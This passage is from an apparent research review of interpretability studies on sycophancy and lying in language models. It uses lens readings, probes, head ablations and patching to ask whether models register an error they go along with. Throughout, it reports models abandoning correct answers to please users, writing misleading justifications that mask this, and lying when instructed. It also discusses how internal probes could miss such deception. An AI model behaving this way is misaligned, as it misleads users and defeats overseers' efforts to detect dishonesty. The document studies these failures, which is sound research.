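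A model can agree less with a suggested answer without giving more correct answers. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B moved to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning. Feng and colleagues see these shifts as independent reasoning, but when the original answer was correct, the third option is wrong.

To follow the change inside the models, they trained tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and measured

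$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(\text{unbiased answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{sycophantic answer})$$

Feng and colleagues measured the difference between how strongly the model leans towards its unbiased answer, which it gives when the prompt contains no suggestion, and how strongly it leans towards the suggested answer. A positive value means it favours the unbiased answer, and a negative value means it favours the suggestion. They took this measurement at every layer, at ten stages of the reasoning. At each stage they interrupted the text and added "Therefore, the best answer is (", so each measurement estimates what the model would answer if it had to stop there.

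Before the model wrote any reasoning, its final layers favoured the suggested option, though less strongly if the prompt asked it to think step by step. In the early layers, neither option clearly led, much as in models that answer directly.

The leaning then changed as the model wrote. Feng and colleagues sorted the answers by whether the model followed the suggestion without reasoning and with it. Adding up their counts for the three open models gives these shares:

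| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the unbiased answer | Keeps the unbiased answer | 48% |
| Follows the suggestion | Keeps the unbiased answer | 26% |
| Follows the suggestion | Follows the suggestion | 21% |
| Keeps the unbiased answer | Follows the suggestion | 5% |

In the 21% that followed the suggestion both times, the lean towards it grew stronger during the reasoning. In the 5%, the model first favoured its unbiased answer, then moved away from it as it reasoned. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed at the input.

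Their sorting produces part of this pattern, because a group of answers that reasoning changed has to start on one side and end on the other. The lens readings also show that the change was gradual and went in one direction. The readings combine factual questions with moral dilemmas, and the unbiased answer to a factual question can be wrong. The movement they show, towards or away from a suggestion, is therefore not always the loss of a correct answer.

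Feng and colleagues also tracked about 50 internal features per model, found by searching for the word "sycophantic" in a public database. When reasoning corrected the model, these features faded in the first half of the text, which they contrast with "a late-stage override at the output level". They describe this analysis as illustrative, and some of the features have labels such as "fans" and "Democratic". They read only one layer per model, so the analysis can't show whether later layers reverse an answer.

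### What "masks" means

According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning mitigates "yet masks" sycophancy. Masking means that the model still follows the suggestion but now gives an argument for it. On moral dilemmas, the argument usually listed only the advantages of the suggested option. In the most common pattern on factual questions, the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the model then abruptly switched to the suggested one. Other cases included calculation errors and invented facts.

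The text's length, sentence structure and vocabulary hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion, so they give a reader few clues to its influence. In one algebra problem, Qwen2.5-7B made several mistakes, arrived at a total of 2, and then chose the user's suggestion of 12.5. It never found the correct answer, 12, and its working did not support the option it chose.

Feng and colleagues call such justifications deceptive, but models of this size also make algebra mistakes when nobody suggests an answer. The researchers categorized errors only in answers that followed a suggestion, so there is no baseline rate for the same errors. The abrupt switches are stronger evidence, because the answer contradicts the written argument.

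### Finding the sentence that changes the answer

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with the user. The four models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three are versions of Llama and Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the fourth is Falcon-H1R-7B. The user asks school science questions that each model answered correctly more than half the time in a neutral setting. Before asking one, the user talks about an exam or a family event for several turns, then suggests a wrong answer.

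To locate a commitment, Duszenko cuts the reasoning just before a sentence, lets the model finish it 20 times, and records how often the final answer is correct. He then repeats this with the sentence included. The importance of sentence $s_k$ is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{accuracy without } s_k - \text{accuracy with } s_k$$

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 4 of 20 with it, the importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one at −0.5 or below is an anchor for correct reasoning.

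In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events are most common at the edges of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. After it has written four sentences, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer is +5.4. The fifth sentence mentions the destroyed village and leans towards the user's answer, and the value drops to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds go from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it. In the next sentence the model writes that earthquakes and volcanoes are "definitely related", but it still ends with the user's answer.

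This is a clear case of a correct answer that leads and then disappears from one sentence to the next. The model's text also includes a bad reason for the change.

Some of the data don't fit the idea that a single sentence commits the model. In the Llama-based model, Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations, but only 101 of the conversations ended in agreement. About 87% of those 101 contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the rest, so the typical affected conversation must contain many. Accuracy can't fall by 50 percentage points more than twice in one text unless it recovers in between, so either the model goes back and forth repeatedly or the measurements are noisy. The Llama-based model also judged whether each continuation was correct, which may have added errors.

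### Internal states compared with the words

Duszenko trained linear probes on the model's state at the end of each sentence. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct-reasoning anchors with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50% even if one class is much more common.

Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, scored 55% to 68%, and probes at the anchor scored 73% to 78%. Duszenko considers the first range close to chance and rejects the idea that the prompt determines the agreement. This fits the Llama-based model, where probe accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. But in the smallest Qwen model it rose only from 68% to 77%, so most of what the probe could detect was already there before the model began reasoning.

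He also compared the probes with a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains. For this comparison he lowered the importance threshold to 0.2.

| Model | Probe on internal states (%) | Classifier on words (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9 | 76.7 | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2 | 72.3 | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0 | 74.4 | −0.4 |
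| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2 | 75.9 | −8.7 |

Duszenko suggests that the Llama-based model suppresses its knowledge of the correct answer, and that the suppression leaves a trace in its states. But the probe also has more context than the word classifier, which uses only a list of words from one sentence. The state at the end of a sentence draws on the whole conversation, including which option the user suggested. The 15.2-point gap could reflect that context rather than a suppressed answer. A language model that read the whole conversation would be a fairer comparison.

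Falcon-H1R combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a separate running state. Duszenko proposes that the signal moves into that state, where probes on the residual stream can't detect it. As evidence, he reports that probes at three later layers, including layer 34, scored exactly 50%. But he also reports a score of 79.3% at layer 34 for separating the two kinds of anchor. A probe that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, so the training of some Falcon probes may have failed. The 8.7-point deficit is therefore weak evidence about how the architecture stores agreement.

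### Layer readings during ordinary reasoning

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models reasoning without a misleading suggestion. It applied the logit lens after each reasoning step in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and treated a model as committed when the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. This measure agreed with whether the text had already stated the correct answer on 61.9% of steps.

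On average, the probability of the correct answer was near chance in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and often jumped near the end. If late layers commonly suppressed correct answers during reasoning, the average should fall there, although it can rise even if the probability falls in some individual cases.

Li and colleagues argue that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing text that looks like deliberation. Of the mismatches they flagged, 58% were steps at which the reading hardly changed. But a reading that stays near zero also hardly changes. For example, when a model has written "Paris" and is about to write "Let me check", there is no reason to expect the lens to show "Paris" as the next token. The reading settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it in only 1.4% of the flagged mismatches.

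Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found stronger evidence of early commitment in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal states partway through its reasoning. Probes that read one token's state performed near chance, but probes that combined the states of many tokens worked well. On general-knowledge questions, these probes could often predict the final answer from the start, long before another language model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-reading model improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer.

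In one example, DeepSeek-R1 is asked about Python 3 and at first favours the answer that fits Python 2, with its confidence rising above 90%. After it writes about the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe switch to another option. A strong internal lead can therefore disappear because the model revised its answer while reasoning.

### What a reading at the last token can show

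When the reasoning already contains an answer, the final token may just repeat it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics. Stopping a model after each step showed that it worked towards the answer gradually, with accuracy rising from 14% after two steps to 56% after the whole chain. But when the models were given a finished chain, they mostly copied the answer written in it. In such a case, the layer readings at the last token trace this copying and can't show whether the model had a different answer earlier.

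However, the answer a model gives at the last token doesn't always follow from its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models. On one set of mathematics problems, the models still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, but corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6%. They may have noticed the error, solved the problem again or remembered the answer from training.

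A correct answer can also be present before the reasoning starts. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it had to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, and the Jacobian lens did so from layer 25. If the model's reasoning had then led to "Sydney", applying either lens only at the last token could have missed the earlier answer.

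Override at the last token is easiest to test when the written reasoning supports the correct answer but the model then outputs the suggested one, as in the abrupt switches that Feng and colleagues found. It would be good evidence of override if, in these cases, the correct answer led in the middle layers and the suggested answer led in the late ones. Feng and colleagues did not plot layer readings for these cases separately, and Duszenko's probes cover only the last quarter of the layers.

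Activation patching is harder to use on chains of reasoning than on direct answers, because two chains differ in length and wording. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mixed states from a correct chain into a new attempt at the same problem. With an equal mixture, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. The transplanted states did not fit the text around them, so the drop gives little evidence about whether the correct answer was available.

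### Model sizes

| Study | Parameters (billions) | Method | Does the prompt suggest an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 7 to 9 | Tuned lens | Yes |
| Duszenko | 1.5 to 8 | Probes on the last quarter of layers | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 7 to 32 | Logit lens on every second layer | No |
| Boppana and colleagues | 1.5 to 671 | Probes over many tokens, one per layer | No |

The largest model that these studies examined internally while it reasoned under a user's suggestion had 9 billion parameters. Evidence on newer commercial models is mostly behavioural. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that accept both images and text, including Grok-4.2-Reasoning, and found that agreement with the user also appears in their written reasoning. Mistral-Small-4 had the highest average rate of agreement, at 61% when the pressure came in a single turn.

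## Does the model register the error it goes along with?

Most researchers who looked inside a model as it gave in to a user studied models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and few of them found a correct answer in the middle layers. Pandey tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and looked for something simpler, a signal that the user is wrong. If a model has this signal and agrees with the user anyway, its output conflicts with information inside the model during the same run.

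### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey built two tasks from TriviaQA questions. In the sycophancy task, the user states a belief about the answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the false-statement task, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, without anyone giving an opinion. Each task has some prompts with a right answer and some with a wrong one. The tasks use different questions, so a head can't rank highly in both just because it responds to a particular topic.

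For each attention head $h$, Pandey measures how much its output at the last prompt token depends on whether the answer is wrong:

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^{h}\,(\bar{v}_h^{+} - \bar{v}_h^{-}) \right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}_h^{+}$ and $\bar{v}_h^{-}$ are the head's average results on prompts with wrong and right answers, respectively, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that writes those results into the residual stream. Pandey ranks the model's $N$ heads separately for each of the two tasks and compares the top $\sqrt{N}$ or so from each ranking. Two random sets of that size would share about one head.

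Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of them appear on both of its lists of 15. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranges from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 when Pandey replaced the false-statement task with another that requires judging correctness, but fell to 5 of 15 when the replacement did not involve correctness.

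Chen and colleagues object that these heads probably track truthfulness, not the user's opinion, because every prompt in the sycophancy task contains an opinion and only its correctness varies. This barely weakens the claim that models register the error, because that claim requires heads that track truthfulness. But it means the ranking is no evidence that the same heads produce agreement.

A more serious problem is that the ranking averages over all prompts, including those on which the model corrected the user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong opinions only 28% of the time in Pandey's main test. A head that helps the model answer "no" to a mistaken user would therefore rank highly, and it would probably also help the model answer "false" to a false statement. The direction the heads share fits this reading, since in Gemma-2-2B one end promotes words such as "neither" and "nothing" and the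 other "yup" and "agreed". The signal could be a provisional verdict, which might not persist on the prompts where the model agrees.

Qwen3-8B avoids this problem because it agreed with the user on every held-out prompt. Its two lists still share 25 of 34 heads. A probe that Pandey trained to separate wrong from right opinions in this model also separated false from true statements, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Because the model never disagreed on the held-out prompts, the difference the probe detects is unlikely to reflect disagreement. This is the best evidence in the study that a model can register an error and still go along with it. However, Qwen3-8B scored only 50% when asked to judge statements as true or false, as a model that affirms everything would. The information was in its states but had little influence on its answers, even when there was no user opinion to agree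 with.

### Silencing the shared heads

Pandey tested what the shared heads do by setting their outputs to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

The rise in agreement shows that these heads normally help the model disagree. The steady accuracy is harder to reconcile with the claim that they detect falsehood, because removing the detectors should make the model worse at judging statements. The heads may only pass on a judgement that other components have made. In Gemma-2-2B, the top heads attend to the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, mostly punctuation and words such as "correct", so the information about correctness must already be at those positions. True-or-false answers may then reach the output by another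 route. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since 69% is only 19 points above guessing.

Silencing the shared heads does not change agreement in the same direction in every model. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered agreement by 61 points from 100%. Agreement could not have risen, but if the heads only reduced agreement, silencing them would have left it at 100%. The shared heads must therefore also contribute to agreement, at least in Qwen3-8B.

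For larger models Pandey relies on a different intervention, which removes one direction from the residual stream. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Pandey takes the direction $d$ from the average difference between states on wrong-opinion and right-opinion prompts. Removing it raised Gemma-2-27B's agreement with wrong opinions from 10.5% to 100%. The direction therefore has a large effect, but a model that could no longer answer "no" would also score 100%. Checking whether the model still confirmed correct opinions and rejected false statements would help show whether it had lost an error signal or the ability to answer "no".

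In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages changed agreement by only 3.5 points, no more than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other heads among the model's 5,120 may do the same work. Removing the direction still raised agreement by 10.5 points.

### Less agreement, same heads

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B updates Llama-3.1-70B with new post-training on the same base weights. Pandey found that agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The number of shared heads changed little, from 57 of 72 to 51 of 72. Removing the direction raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one.

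Agreement had more room to rise in the newer model, but that does not fully explain its larger increase. It rose 27 points from 3.5% there, which is 28% of the possible increase, and 10.5 points from 39% in the older model, which is 17%. Pandey infers that the new training weakened whatever produces agreement but left the error signal in place.

That the signal persists is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that corrects 96.5% of mistaken users has to register their mistakes somehow. The older model, Llama-3.1-70B, is more informative. It had much the same heads but agreed with mistaken users far more often, which counts against the idea that it agreed because it lacked the means to notice errors. This doesn't show that it noticed the particular errors it agreed with.

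Pandey also trained two small models against sycophancy, using 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On different test prompts from the earlier ones, agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The error signal changed much less, with probe scores going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. A placebo run, which shuffled the preferred and rejected answers at random, changed the scores by no more than 0.002.

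### The layer pattern at 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters

Pandey looked for override directly in three of the models, using 200 prompt pairs for each. He separated the prompts where the model agreed with a wrong opinion from those where it corrected the user. At every layer, he used the logit lens to get the log-odds between the model's answer token and the opposite one. He then averaged these within each group and subtracted the agreeing group's average from the correcting group's.

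| Model | Largest difference | Layer of the largest difference | Difference at the last layer | Excess of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets a peak before the last layer as a sign that the model detects the error and then overrides it. By this measure, the override pattern is strong at 2 billion parameters and gone at 70 billion, although both models have heads that respond to false claims. Pandey suggests that large models produce agreement through so many components that no single layer shows a reversal.

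The measure compares two groups of prompts, however, and does not follow any one answer through the layers. Suppose an override happens exactly as Pandey describes. On prompts where the model ends by agreeing, "no" leads by 3 in the middle layers and "yes" leads by 2 at the end. On the other prompts, "no" leads by 4 throughout. What the measure shows then depends on which answer it scores:

| Score counts towards | Difference midway | Difference at the end |
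|---|---|---|
| "No" on every prompt | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − (−2) = 6 |
| The model's own final answer | 4 − (−3) = 7 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

If a higher score always means more support for "no", a real override makes the difference between the correcting and agreeing groups grow until the last layer, as it did in Llama-3.1-70B. If a higher score means more support for the model's own final answer, as Pandey's description suggests, an override makes the difference peak midway. But a lens biased towards "no" in the middle layers of every prompt would produce the same peak, because it would raise the correcting group's score and lower the agreeing group's. Pandey tested significance by shuffling the prompts between the groups, which doesn't rule out this bias. A plot of the agreeing prompts alone would show whether "no" ever led on them.

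Mistral-7B's peak also comes very late, at layer 30 of 32. Models generally switch from representing intermediate content to predicting the next token at that depth, so the decline after the peak may have little to do with sycophancy.

Halawi and colleagues found no effect of model size with false demonstrations, but this doesn't contradict Pandey's result, because their largest model had 20 billion parameters and Pandey tested nothing between 7 and 70 billion. Pandey's three models also come from three different developers, so the trend could reflect differences in training as much as size. A better test would use false demonstrations on several sizes of one recent model family, up to 70 billion parameters.

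### Answers that a model changed to suit the user

The evidence most relevant to belief comes from prompts on which a model gave in to the user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's answers to MMLU science questions, then asked the questions again with a short biography claiming expertise and a statement of which answer the user believed. They kept the cases in which the model changed its answer to match the user's, and paired each with a case in which it kept its answer to the same question with the same biography.

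They also trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and transferred well to the others. On the answers that the model had changed to suit the user, the probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, so the signal they use to recognise other false statements doesn't identify these wrong answers.

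We would expect this if the user's opinion had redirected retrieval, so that the model's states represent "B" as its answer in the ordinary way. The states might instead represent the answer as false in some other form. Ying and colleagues favour a version of this second explanation, because a probe trained on all the kinds of claim together, including changed answers, did well on every one. They propose that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of claim.

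The joint probe is weak evidence that models use a general direction, because a classifier trained on examples of sycophancy can combine a feature for ordinary truth with a separate feature for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B's states along the general direction, its preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell slightly, by 0.07 in log-probability, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of claim raised it by 0.05 on average.

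Later training seems to widen the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on changed answers in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Even 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

Pandey attributes the disagreement to differences in method. Probes trained on the whole state pick up features of a particular task, while the average difference between states keeps mostly what the tasks share. The two studies also measure different things. Pandey labels whether the user is wrong and probes the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. Ying and colleagues label whether the model gave in and probe the answer itself. A model could register a false claim while it processes the question and then give an answer that its states do not mark as false. Both studies could be right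 about such a model, and it would be odd to call its answer a lie.

### Models told to lie

When a researcher instructs a model to lie, its output differs by design from the information it has, so this is a good test of whether override is the mark of such a gap. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave Llama-2-70B-chat easy true-or-false statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies. They used only statements that a much smaller version of the model had judged correctly and confidently. Some prompts asked for honest answers and others for lies. To get a one-word answer, they also supplied the start of the reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely".

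With the best honest prompts the model was right more than 95% of the time, and with the best lying prompts less than 5%. A model that had no information about which statements were true would be right about half the time, whatever its instructions. To be wrong more than 95% of the time with the lying prompts, the model must compute something about the truth of each statement in that run and answer against it, which makes this active knowledge in the sense used for sycophancy.

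The model treats an instruction to lie differently from an instruction to swap labels. Campbell and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. With that prompt, the model still judged 81% of the science statements correctly, in a format where a lying prompt brought it to 4%. This suggests that a model told to lie is doing more than swapping two words, although it may still be playing a role that the prompt assigned to it.

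To find where in the model the answer changes, Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to detect whether a statement is true. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, with accuracy up to 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, many had accuracy as low as 10%, so they reliably gave the opposite answer. A natural interpretation is that the model works out whether the statement is true and then reverses the result, though the late probes may only be reading the word that the model is about to output.

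Patching points to the same layers. Copying the outputs of all the heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Within those layers, 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's total, were found to matter for the result. These heads were chosen using 50 science statements, and the table gives accuracy on all six topics.

| Topic | Told to be honest | Told to lie | Told to lie, 46 heads patched |
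|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% |

Campbell and colleagues compare this to the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found, since the honest and lying runs also diverge at a middle layer. But a lens probably wouldn't show a correct answer that is later lost. Campbell and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention output adds to the lead of "True" over "False", and found that layers before 40 add little or nothing and layers 45 to 75 add most of it. The reversal happens around layers 19 to 23, long before either word has much support, so by the time a lens could read an answer, it would already be the false one.

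Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to a lying model in *Can LLMs Lie?*. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and read every layer at every position, including the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. At these separator tokens, the middle and late layers showed the candidate lies "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with no sign in this example of "Canberra" leading and then losing. The last layer switched to the next separator token, as the model's format requires. Many tokens show the same kind of late switch when the model tells the truth.

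Their interventions trace the lie to early layers. In 200 examples, disabling the MLP blocks at the separator tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth instead. Information about the subject of the question reaches the separator tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token around layer 13. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same model, no answer was readable before layer 17. The true answer must have been available in some form, since the model gave it when the blocks were disabled, but it does not seem to have reached the output position before the lie did.

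Some further evidence suggests that truth stays readable under such instructions. Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled the true ones as lies because they broke the request. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its predictions gives 0.72, so the probe had learned a good deal about literal truth despite the pretence.

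Pandey also tested instructed lying, in seven models. The heads that responded most to an instruction to lie overlapped by 25% to 74% (median 36%) with those that responded to a user's error, compared with 67% for false statements. The overlap is well above chance, but the comparison is between a prompt that asks for a lie and one that asks for honesty, so some of the heads may respond to the request rather than detect errors.

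### Does a middle-layer answer count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next word. They compare this to natural selection, which favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps. Some critics hold that a system trained to predict the next word cannot have beliefs, and the paper replies that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it.

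Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but this doesn't work for a model because it can't collect winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

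To count as accurate, the representation should be right about things we have reason to think the model knows. GPT-J's midway answers after false demonstrations meet this standard only moderately well. They are more accurate than guessing, but already much less accurate than its midway answers after correct demonstrations. After a user states a wrong opinion, there is usually no correct midway answer to judge.

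Coherence requires the marks to be consistent, so that a claim and its negation are not both marked true. Deng's experiments with negation come close to testing this, and the later layers did better in them than the middle ones. By this standard, the final answer is a better candidate for belief than the provisional one.

Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. A lens reading scores words, and the words differ from task to task: "positive" for a film review, "B" for an exam question, "Ottawa" for a capital. These readings therefore have no common marker for "true" to compare across subjects. Probes for truth do better, since those of Ying and colleagues worked across five kinds of statement, but they fail on answers that a model changed to please a user.

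The standard of use needs care when a model's output and belief may differ. A wrong output doesn't show that the model ignored the truth, because lying also requires using the truth. Llama-2-70B met the standard well under the lying prompts, since its answers depended on whether each statement was true. The comparable evidence for a midway answer in GPT-J would be that the model relies on it in other tasks. Pandey's error signal is an intermediate case, because removing it changes what most of the tested models do, but silencing the heads in Qwen3-8B produced a change in the wrong direction.

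### How often a positive reading would be right

Even if some lost answers are cases where a model contradicts what it has worked out, reading the layers may not identify them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 answers are wrong and 10% of these are knowing misstatements, in which the model worked out the right answer in the same run but gave a different one. A correct answer leads in the middle layers in 60% of the knowing misstatements and 20% of the other errors.

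| | Correct answer led midway | It did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing misstatements | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other errors | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All wrong answers | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 answers with a positive reading, 60 (25%) are knowing misstatements and the other 180 are ordinary mistakes. A positive reading raises the probability of a knowing misstatement from 10% to 25%.

The 20% false alarm rate is plausible. Lu and colleagues found a correct answer in the middle layers for 21.7% of Llama-3.2-3B's errors on factual questions in other languages, where nobody had misled the model. The 10% figure for knowing misstatements is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. A positive reading would be right about 3% of the time if only 1% of wrong answers were knowing misstatements, and 75% of the time if half were.

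The 60% hit rate may be too high. In the experiments on instructed lying, the model seems to reverse or replace the truth before any answer is readable, so a lens might miss most deliberate falsehoods of this kind. If it detected only 20% of them while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%, a positive reading would leave the probability unchanged at 10%.

The same calculation works for Pandey's probes if we generously assume that they separate knowing misstatements from other errors as well as they separate false statements from true ones. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a probe with an area under the curve of 0.85 that catches 60% of knowing misstatements would also flag about 11% of the other errors. About 37% of the errors it flagged would then be knowing misstatements. With the area of 0.61 that Pandey measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe would flag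 about 44% of the other errors, and about 13% of the errors it flagged would be knowing misstatements.
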